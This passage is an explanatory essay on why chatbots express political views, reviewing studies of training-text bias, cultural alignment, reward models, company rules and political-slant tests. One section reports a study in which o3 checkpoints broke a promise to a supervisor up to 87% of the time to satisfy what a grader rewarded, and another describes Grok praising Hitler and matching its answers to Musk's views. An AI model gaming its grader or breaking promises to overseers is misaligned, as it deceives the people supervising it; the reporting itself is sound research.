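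Ideology in this sense is less a party programme than a set of ideas that often appear together. Farrell quotes an example in Programmable Mutter's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, a review of Weatherby's book *Language Machines*. A language model summarised *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work of critical theory, fairly accurately. It then got a colleague's lesser-known book about critical theory and mathematics wrong, and kept attributing to it the claim that mathematics is socially constructed. Weatherby guesses that this happened because few people have written about the two subjects together, and many who have either make that claim or belong to the far right and accuse critical theorists of making it. On this account, the model had little text about the book itself, so it reproduced a familiar set of ideas from the culture war. Weatherby concludes that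 such models can be "forensic with respect to ideology".

Pasquinelli's thesis explains little about why a chatbot expresses a particular view, because a network of the same design would favour cancelling student debt if its training text and ratings favoured it. His account may be right about where neural networks came from without explaining why one answers "no". Weatherby's example is more useful because it suggests that answers should drift towards familiar bundles of ideas wherever there is little training text, which researchers could check. So far, though, the example is only one error with a plausible explanation.

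Farrell and colleagues similarly predict that models will be most accurate about what is common in their data. They also argued in 2025 that these systems were nothing like intelligent agents and that more data and computing power would not change this. That claim has weakened as chatbots have become agents that carry out long tasks, but the social argument does not depend on it. Whether or not a chatbot is intelligent, it can connect a user indirectly to thousands of writers, as a newspaper does for its reader.

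### Stereotypes in word statistics

Researchers measured social attitudes in text well before today's chatbots existed, using word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "loan" ends up near "debt" and far from "tulip".

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of association. A list of numbers has no reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues measured closeness instead. For each word *w*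 they computed

s(w) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

and then compared two groups of words:

effect size = (average s for flowers − average s for insects) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the flower and insect words

In a made-up example where flowers average 0.06, insects average −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the effect size is 0.12 ÷ 0.08, or 1.5. An effect size of zero would mean that both groups have the same average in the embeddings.

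Caliskan and colleagues used flowers and insects to check that their method worked. In embeddings from a large collection of web text, they also found that names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, and that men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words. How strongly an occupation was associated with women also closely matched the share of its workers who were women. The embeddings therefore contained both a prejudice and a fact about the division of labour, with nothing to distinguish the two.

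In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Nikhil Garg and colleagues trained separate word embeddings on American text from each decade of the twentieth century and compared them with census data. As women entered an occupation, its gender association in the text shifted too. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames changed from words for barbarity towards words for passivity and restraint.

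This is fairly good evidence that simple systems reflect the society behind their training data, because only the text changed. It also shows that a model reflects a particular period. Weatherby told Robin Manley that a language model gives access to a slice of recent written language, and that he thinks the meanings it produces heavily favour the present. He has seen errors that seemed to come from internet memes, which may not be typical of spoken English.

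Still, an embedding does not express opinions. Associating a surname with an adjective is very different from arguing against a loan policy.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters each. The models' developers have published their training text, which barely overlaps between models. The researchers randomly sampled four pretraining collections and the example conversations used in OLMo 3's post-training, and took the whole of a smaller post-training collection of preferred and rejected answers. After excluding code, mathematics and non-English text, they had about 1.4 million documents. Two other language models sorted these into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, where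 "neutral" included everything unrelated to politics.

| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
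| Example conversations | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. This count measures what people write and developers keep, which probably doesn't mirror what people think. American presidential elections are usually close, and no recent one has split anywhere near two to one.

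It is also weak evidence about any single issue, because the two groups of documents were partly about different subjects. Left-leaning documents often covered minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones often covered taxation, gun laws and Christianity. Ceron and colleagues therefore compared text and models on eight policy issues, including migration, the environment, social welfare, and law and order.

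To find a model's stance, they used 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These are websites that ask voters to agree or disagree with proposals and then match them with parties. Each statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and one with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 wordings of the instructions and drew 30 answers each time at temperature 1, which comes to 2,160 answers per statement. They then calculated

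Stance(p, m) = (1 / |J_p|) × Σ a(p, j) × r(m, j), summed over the statements j in J_p

Here *p* is a policy, *m* is a model, and J_p is the set of statements the model answered that bear on the policy. The term *a* is +1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. The term *r* is the model's response, from −1 for disagreement to +1 for agreement.

Suppose only two statements bore on expanding social welfare. The first says the state should cancel student debt, so *a* is +1. A model that answers "no" 71% of the time has an *r* of 0.29 − 0.71, or −0.42. The second says students should pay higher fees, so *a* is −1, and the model disagrees strongly, with an *r* of −0.62. The products, −0.42 and +0.62, average 0.10. This invented model therefore counts as very slightly in favour of expanding social welfare, even though it usually answers "no" to cancelling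 student debt.

Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document in the training text supported or opposed each policy. A collection's stance on a policy is (S − O) ÷ (S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O is the number of opposing ones. A collection with 600 supporting and 400 opposing documents has a stance of 0.2.

The models' policy stances largely matched those in the text, in both direction and strength. Across the eight issues, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for the versions of OLMo 3 and was 0.88 for Falcon2. Pythia's was 0.66, which Ceron and colleagues could not distinguish from zero, partly because Pythia gave so many unusable answers. Stances were weakest on law and order in most of the text collections and most of the models.

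OLMo 3 leaned the same way before and after post-training, though the base model's answers were less consistent. This suggests that its leanings reflect the society behind its pretraining text, rather than being created afterwards by its developer. But the post-training text was even more lopsided in the same direction, so the developer's choices also favoured those leanings. Results from one model family are not enough to determine how much the pretraining text and the developer's choices each contributed.

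The average correlation of 0.88 is uncertain because each correlation comes from only eight points. For Falcon2, the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The average covers seven pairings of a model with a collection, but five involve versions of OLMo 3, so they are far from independent. Correlation also doesn't measure whether a model's stances are as strong as those in its training text. A model that doubled the strength of every stance would still have a perfect correlation.

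The pretraining collections express very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. If a model correlates at 0.88 with one collection, and that collection correlates at 0.96 with a second, the model must correlate at 0.71 or higher with the second, even if it was never trained on it. The study therefore cannot show that Falcon2 follows RefinedWeb in particular rather than English web text in general, or that the text causes the model's stances.

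The language models used to classify the documents may share the leanings they are supposed to measure. Two checks suggest that they got the direction of the imbalance right, though the exact ratios are less reliable. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifiers found 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they probably undercounted the left. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles by the known leaning of the news outlet, without a classifier, and found the same imbalance in the three pretraining collections they could check.

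Ceron and colleagues say that they found an association, not a cause. To show a cause, someone would have to train two copies of a model on collections that differ only in their stance on, say, student debt, and see whether the answers differ. Ceron and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues that also found a strong correlation with training data, on issues from United States Supreme Court cases. This second correlation makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show a cause either.

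### Whose society?

Even if training text explains a chatbot's leaning, that text may not come from the user's own society. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's models with surveys from 107 countries and territories. They later extended the work to GPT-4o. They used ten survey questions that place each country on a map of values with two axes. One runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. They told each model in English to answer as an average human being, a "typical person" or a "world citizen".

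GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The other models were also closest to countries in Protestant Europe or the English-speaking world. These positions clearly don't represent the average human being. GPT-4o's resemblance to Finland probably arose by chance from a mixture of mostly English text and later training, rather than from Finnish writing, which can make up only a small part of what such a model learns from. Tao and colleagues list the English prompts, the training text and the values of the American developers as possible causes, but could not separate their effects.

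Later work has found similar patterns in newer models. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions about economic and social issues. They used 14 languages and 11 wordings of the instructions in each. Every model's answers differed significantly between languages. Answers in English tended to be strongly left-wing and libertarian. The smaller of two Aya models came out as right-wing and authoritarian in Turkish, although it used the same weights in every language.

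A model's answers to questions in Turkish do not necessarily reflect what Turkish speakers think. Gurgurov and colleagues did not compare the answers with surveys, and Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries and languages that changing the language does not reliably bring a model's answers into line with national surveys. Prompting in another language may draw on a different part of the written record, but not necessarily a representative one. Some of the gaps may also come from missing answers. The larger Aya model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the questions in Persian, compared with fewer than 1% of those in English.

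Society also shapes how a chatbot talks. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) examines a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When Roose asked for its internal code name, which was Sydney, the chatbot apologised, refused and explained why, as polite English speakers do when they decline to answer a question. A chatbot that apologises and declines to take sides on student debt may also be following a social convention, regardless of who decided that it should decline.

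A study of Straattaal compares models directly with people inside and outside a group. Straattaal is a way of speaking Dutch that grew up in cities with many migrants and borrows words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan families. *Doekoe*, for example, means money. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 Dutch speakers and seven language models. The people took the Implicit Association Test, and the models took a chatbot version in which they assigned each word in a list to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. On the chatbot version, a score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency.

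Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while the smaller Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. People and models also rated Straattaal and standard Dutch on scales from 0 to 100. People placed Straattaal 45 points closer to "with migration background" than standard Dutch, and GPT-5.1 placed it 50 points closer. Models can evidently reproduce a social association that is specific to one country and not especially prominent in English text.

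Oldenhof and colleagues also told the models to answer as someone who does, or does not, consider themselves a Straattaal speaker. Without either instruction, the models' evaluations were about 12 points from those they gave as non-speakers and 56 points from those they gave as speakers. The default evaluations were closer to the non-speaker ones on five of the six scales. This may be partly because of how developers filter training text. Oldenhof and colleagues cite research showing that automatic filters for low-quality text disproportionately remove text in non-standard varieties. Straattaal speakers may therefore appear in the training text mostly as a subject other people write about.

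### Narrower and more extreme than people

A chatbot that mirrored society would express opinions in the same proportions as people do. If seven in ten people opposed cancelling student debt, it would oppose it in seven of ten answers, or report the split. But a low temperature setting alone can turn a 71% lean towards "no" into a "no" nearly every time, and training can make its answers even less varied.

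In the Straattaal figures, some models varied much less than people. When people compared the social class of the two ways of speaking, their answers had a standard deviation of 19 points. GPT-5.1's had a standard deviation of 5, even though the researchers varied the wording and asked it to answer from different points of view. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two Gemma models also stayed below 8. The remaining three models varied about as much as people or considerably more. More varied answers did not always reflect people's views more accurately, since the most variable model, Qwen3-30B, on average reversed the association with class.

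Gurgurov and colleagues found another kind of narrowing, across languages. The smaller Aya model's answers were spread over several parts of the political map, depending on the language, while the larger model's clustered tightly on the libertarian left for nearly all languages. Yet more pairs of languages differed significantly in the larger model. On social questions, 53 of 91 pairs did, compared with 28 in the smaller model. This may be because the larger model's answers within each language were more consistent, which makes small gaps detectable. Farrell and colleagues worry that models will make culture more uniform, though they suggest that developers could build groups of differing models that argue with each other.

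A chatbot asked to speak for a particular group may exaggerate that group's views. Relative to standard Dutch, real speakers of Straattaal rated it about 21 points higher than non-speakers did. When the models played the two roles, the gap was 68 points. The models playing speakers rated Straattaal above standard Dutch, which the real speakers probably did not do, since participants as a whole rated it 44 points lower. Only 20 people counted as consistent speakers, so the 21-point figure is uncertain, but it would have to be badly wrong to explain the difference between the human and model results.

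People sometimes give more stereotyped answers than chatbots do. Oldenhof and colleagues gave 40 people the same word-assignment task they had given the models, and in 100 of 160 rounds people sorted every word according to the stereotype. The models' choices varied more from word to word. The people probably noticed what the task was about and applied a rule.

Instructions to play a nationality had equally uneven effects in the older study by Tao and colleagues. When GPT-4o was told to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, its distance from real Jordanians fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For about 29% of countries, however, the instruction did not improve the match or made it worse. The match worsened most for Finland, where the distance grew from 0.20 when GPT-4o answered as an average human being to 2.43 when it was told to be Finnish.

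## How do developers change the views a chatbot gives?

A developer can change what a chatbot says about student debt without changing its pretraining text. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used opinion polls to measure such changes. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over. They called the dataset OpinionQA. The models are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

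### Poll answers before and after human feedback

One question in OpinionQA is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The possible answers are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". The researchers took the probability a model gave each answer and rescaled the four figures to add up to 100%. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from late 2022, gave about 55% to "a great deal", 45% to "a fair amount" and almost nothing to the other two.

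Suppose the public splits 40%, 20%, 25% and 15% (invented figures). A simple count of mismatches would ignore the order of the answers, although "a fair amount" is much closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement along the scale that turns one split into the other. To get from the model's split to the public's, 15% of the answers must cross from the first option to the second, 40% from the second to the third, and 15% from the third to the fourth. That adds up to 0.70 steps. The score for one question is

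alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

which here gives 1 − 0.70 ÷ 3, or about 0.77. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers averaged this over all the questions.

All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and a good education, and the newer ones matched the general public less well than the base models did. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives, but its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a level of agreement that no large group of Democrats would reach.

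The raters may explain part of the shift. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's raters were mostly young and had college degrees, much like the people its models came to resemble. Hardly any were 65 or over, and the models matched that age group badly. But the base models, which were trained without raters, also matched it badly, so the raters can't fully explain the poor match.

AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled a base model, so learning from human feedback does not push every model towards liberal answers. Something about OpenAI's raters, instructions or data probably pushed its models that way. The nine models also differed in size, data and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

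### What reward models and graders favour

In feedback training the reward model stands between the raters and the chatbot. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven open reward models from 2023 directly. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, on the assumption that

probability that raters prefer answer 1 = e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. If "no" to cancelling student debt scores 1.1 points more than "yes", the reward model predicts that raters would pick "no" three times in four. How far this moves the chatbot depends on a setting that limits how much training may pull it away from its starting point. At one value of that setting, a gap of 1.1 points triples the odds of "no", as in the earlier invented example.

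Elle put OpinionQA questions to the reward models and turned their scores into percentages. The models differed considerably in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's models.

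The difference may be real, since the raters and the answers were different. It may also come partly from the arithmetic. If a reward model gives four answers similar scores, the percentages will each be close to 25%, and the closest group will be the most evenly divided one. A model with no leaning would then appear to share that group's views. The same could be true of the base models in the 2023 study, which had not yet learned to answer confidently.

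Elle's tests of stereotypes do not have this problem, because they look only at which answer scores highest. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, the Christian confesses, and the question asks who probably planted the bomb. Some of the reward models tended to score stereotyped answers highest, though they did not share the same stereotypes. Elle found no evidence that instructions could steer them away from their biases. A developer who trains a chatbot with such a model can pass those biases on to it without anyone at the company having chosen them.

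Developers now also train models heavily with automated graders, which score their work on coding and other tasks. A model may learn to do the task well or to produce whatever the grader rewards, and its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and a second version on documents in which those preferences were swapped.

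Each version was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. What the copies had learned about the grader therefore changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. In 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on style during training, while conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change.

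Højmark and colleagues tested promises and coding style, not politics, and the copies they tested lacked the safety training that a finished product gets. Still, the result complicates the developer reading. If political answers work the same way, a chatbot's "no" on student debt would depend on what the model has learned about its graders, even where the company's written rules call for something else.

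### Prejudice about dialect

Training can also change what a model says about a group of people without changing how it treats them. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. The texts did not mention race. The models associated the writers of African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models were also more likely to convict these writers and to sentence them to death.

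When the researchers openly asked about Black people, the same models gave much more favourable answers. Human-feedback training widened the gap between the models' open and hidden attitudes. Raters can easily see and mark down an insulting sentence about Black people, but they would have to compare many answers to notice that a model gives worse jobs to people who write in a certain way.

Newer work suggests that the problem persists. Elle cites a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues that found dialect bias in reward models, which would make the bias hard to remove by training with those models. The Straattaal tests by Oldenhof and colleagues also found stereotyped associations in recent models, but they did not compare the models before and after post-training, so they do not show whether the gap that Hofmann and colleagues found has grown or shrunk.

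The favourable answers that chatbots give openly seem to be the developer's work. Their hidden associations are easier to explain as left over from the pretraining text, and the view that outputs reflect society fits them better.

### Models from different companies and countries

If companies' choices matter, models from different companies should give different views. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested this without asking for opinions. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, with plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then gave each description to the same model in a new conversation and had it rate the writer's probable view of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

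American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison mixes the effects of developers' choices and language, because Chinese text on the web also differs from English text. Comparisons between models from the same country, writing in the same language, are more informative. In English, Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and minority groups, while xAI's Grok was relatively more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. In Chinese, Baidu's model was closer to official Chinese positions than Alibaba's was. Buyl and colleagues link this difference to Baidu's focus on its home market.

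The paper's title overstates its evidence. Buyl and colleagues did not ask the creators about their ideology, and they say they could not identify what caused the differences because most companies publish too little about how they build their models. A company's choice of pretraining text could produce the same pattern as its post-training.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tried to separate the developers' influence from that of the training data by comparing base models with their finished chat versions, using seven pairs from three Western and four Chinese companies. In one of their scenarios, a military plane from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. The model has to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and kept only the scenarios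 in which the answers to the two questions usually named different countries, as they would if the model had a real preference.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. Its base model was close to neutral about China, with a score equivalent to choosing it about 46% of the time, but this rose to 95% after post-training. Models from all three Western companies moved against China, while those from three of the four Chinese companies moved in its favour. The exception was 01.AI's Yi. The model from France's Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French.

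The Qwen result is strong evidence that post-training can create a stated preference. The evidence for a general pattern is weaker. If each model were equally likely to move towards or away from its maker's side, at least six of the seven would move the same way, either towards or away, about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Mistral's model put so little probability on either permitted answer in English that its score there means little. A base model could also have a leaning that a multiple-choice test misses, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. The phrase "humans, not data" is misleading, because post-training consists largely of data too. The study doesn't show whether Alibaba wanted a model that sides with China or got one by accident, for instance because raters found such answers natural.

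### Tests of political slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second largest, although Musk presents its chatbot as an alternative to "woke" AI. On average, people could not tell Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral ones.

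An answer can seem slanted without being biased. If one side of a dispute has the facts wrong, an accurate answer will seem slanted to that side, which is why Hall accepts that neutrality has limits. But many of the questions were about values. One was whether the United States should keep the death penalty, and the answer from an Alibaba model was no, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. The team also found that a simple instruction to be neutral made answers seem less slanted, which shows how easily whoever writes the instructions can change the result.

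The Washington Post put the same questions to newer models in June 2026, as Schaul (2026) describes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. Each model had to answer in at most 30 words and without the first person, so the test measured stance and not whether a chatbot would say "I think". A reporter marked each answer by hand as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The newspaper repeated every question five times to check that the results were stable. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures for all six models, and the table shows them beside what each company says it wants.

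| Model | Company's description of its aims | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | "objective by default" | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No reply to the newspaper | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | "Christian values and conservative principles" | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | Equal treatment of political viewpoints | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | "truth-seeking" | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Balanced, favouring no ideology | 7% |

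GPT-5.5 endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and the abolition of the Electoral College. It gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time.

OpenAI and Google told the newspaper that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to give context. Thirty words leave little space for two sides, but Gemini had the same limit, so the limit cannot explain why the others so often gave only one. The test is less informative about how the models answer at normal length, where they might still favor one side but would probably mention the other.

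Other tests broadly agree on the direction, except for Grok. In May 2026, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (News Times, 2026) reports that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The Grok results from Forum AI and The Washington Post don't necessarily conflict, because Forum AI looked at the direction only of answers it had judged biased, while the Post counted arguments in every answer. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that researchers in Denmark, using a voting quiz from the 2022 election, found that the models behind popular chatbots were centrist or left of centre and favoured certain parties.

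How politically slanted DeepSeek appears depends heavily on which model is tested and how. The American public saw its models as neutral in 2025, but a newer one gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers to the Post.

### Company and government rules

Companies have written rules for how their chatbots should handle such questions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should be objective by default and avoid steering users with an agenda. OpenAI has also promised not to use system messages to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective. That promise covers OpenAI's own product, but under the October 2025 rules, a business that builds on the same model can still have it take a side.

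Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution. The company asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, make the best case for most viewpoints when a user wants it, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do". Businesses may change these defaults within limits.

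A doctor who will not discuss student debt with patients usually has a view on it. OpenAI's October 2025 rules, by contrast, allow an assistant to say that it has no opinion. The other company also wants its assistant to be reticent, but its approach does not involve a claim that the system lacks opinions.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring language models bought by federal agencies to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", a phrase that Schaul quotes. The order tells developers not to intentionally build partisan judgements into their models, but it does not stop companies from selling partisan chatbots to the public. Hall complains in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the order gave no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. An agency relying on public perceptions in 2025 might have passed DeepSeek and failed xAI, whereas a count of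 one-sided arguments in 2026 would have put DeepSeek far behind Grok.

Writing a rule is also easier than training a model to follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their makers' published rules, using 2,360 prompts and other language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation.

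### "I have no opinions"

A chatbot asked about student debt may reply that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. Companies train chatbots to give such replies, so the reply may not be reliable evidence of whether the chatbot has opinions. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press report on the company's October 2025 bias evaluation, notes that the evaluation counts it as a fault if ChatGPT acts as though it has personal political opinions.

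A statement is good evidence only if it is more likely to be made when true than when false. Suppose a company has trained a chatbot to deny having opinions in 95% of conversations, whether or not it has any. Its denial is then not evidence either way. Now suppose the training works slightly less well on a chatbot that has opinions, so that it denies them 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a chatbot that has none. Someone who started at fifty-fifty should then respond to a denial by becoming about 52% confident that the chatbot has no opinions, a change so small that the question is hardly worth asking.

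A chatbot's claim to have opinions is no better as evidence than its denial. Pretraining text contains many people saying what they think, so a model can produce "I do have views on this" by continuing a familiar kind of conversation. A company could also reward such replies to make its product warmer. Anthropic's instruction that Claude "needn't deny having opinions" makes a flat denial less likely, but it does not give Claude an opinion. Likewise, OpenAI's evaluation does not remove any opinion ChatGPT may have.

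A model trained to deny having opinions may also still take sides. The feedback-trained models in OpinionQA had learned to avoid taking a stance on contentious issues, yet Santurkar and colleagues found that they chose "refused" as little as 1–2% of the time when offered that option. The models had apparently learned to give the disclaimer in certain kinds of conversation, but not in multiple-choice polls.

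Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not regard language models as having their own opinions, and Khetan and Khetan (2026) say much the same about beliefs in *PoliticsBench*. These are assumptions about how to describe the results, and neither group tested them. Their measurements would be the same if the assumptions were wrong.

### Grok in July 2025

A company can quickly change a chatbot's stated views by rewriting its instructions. In early July 2025, xAI changed the instructions for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. The changes included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction and deleted posts.

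In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the code and instructions around the language model. It said the change was active for 16 hours and made Grok prone to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the underlying model was not the cause. If that is right, the same network produced ordinary replies one week and praise of Hitler the next, without retraining. The Decoder, however, says xAI deliberately neglected safety guidelines while users on X provoked the chatbot.

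In the instructions it published, xAI told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the conversation, but did not mention Hitler. The rest came from the model's training and the posts in its context. The company's choice caused the change, but much of what Grok then said came from the part of society that writes such things online. The request for bluntness brought a whole extremist personality with it, which also fits the character reading.

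The second incident began a few days later, when xAI released Grok 4. Users who asked for its opinion on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians saw it search for Elon Musk's posts before it answered. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinion of its own, and had then searched for what Musk or the company thought so that it could match its answer to their views. xAI changed the instructions again, telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

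In the Washington Post's test a year later, Grok leaned left more often than right overall but gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights. The Decoder points out that this answer matches Musk's public position and suspects deliberate interference, but one matching answer is weak evidence of that. The evidence that xAI has shifted Grok more generally is better. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably along with politics in Washington. The quizzes cannot show whether new training or new instructions caused the change.

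### Deliberate choices and side effects

Qwen's change after post-training and Grok's change under new instructions both support the weaker form of the developer reading, which does not require intent. It is much harder to show that a company meant to produce a particular view. The best evidence would be a written aim, a training method that serves it and behaviour that matches, and all three are found together mostly for how a chatbot answers rather than which view it gives. Google, for example, says it wants balance, and Gemini gives both sides. Even that policy has odd results. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument in favour of the United States using its military to conquer new territory for resources.

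Developers' intentions often explain little about which side a chatbot takes on domestic politics. Gab says that it built Arya on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Chatbots from Gab, DeepSeek and OpenAI all lean the same way despite the companies' different aims, so the cause is more likely something they share, such as similar web text, similar raters, or training on one another's outputs, which The Decoder suggests may have happened with Grok.

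Some evidence suggests that a model's political lean comes from the web text it is trained on. Ceron and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 3 leaned left both before and after post-training. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through twenty political role-plays and had other models score their answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). A base version of Qwen averaged 25.7 and its post-trained version 26.1. These scores probably overstate the lean, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer 15.5. The post-trained version's scores also varied about twice as much from one scenario to the next. Still, the similar averages suggest that post-training can leave a model's domestic politics roughly where it was, even in a model family where Bladon and Bent found a huge change in attitudes to China.

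The case for developer influence is therefore strongest on how openly a chatbot takes sides and, at least for Qwen, on which country it favours. It is weaker on the common lean to the left, which companies seem to inherit and then strengthen, reduce or leave alone. Leaving it alone can also be a choice. OpenAI has published measurements of political bias, and Anthropic told the Post that it tests for bias before every launch. A company that finds a lean in such a test and releases the model anyway has knowingly accepted the lean, even if it did not want it.

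## Does a chatbot keep the same view when the wording, role or user changes?

Anyone testing a chatbot for political bias must choose how to word the questions, which role to give the chatbot and what to tell it about the user. If different choices would have changed the answer, the answer reflects something less settled than an opinion.

### The same question in other words

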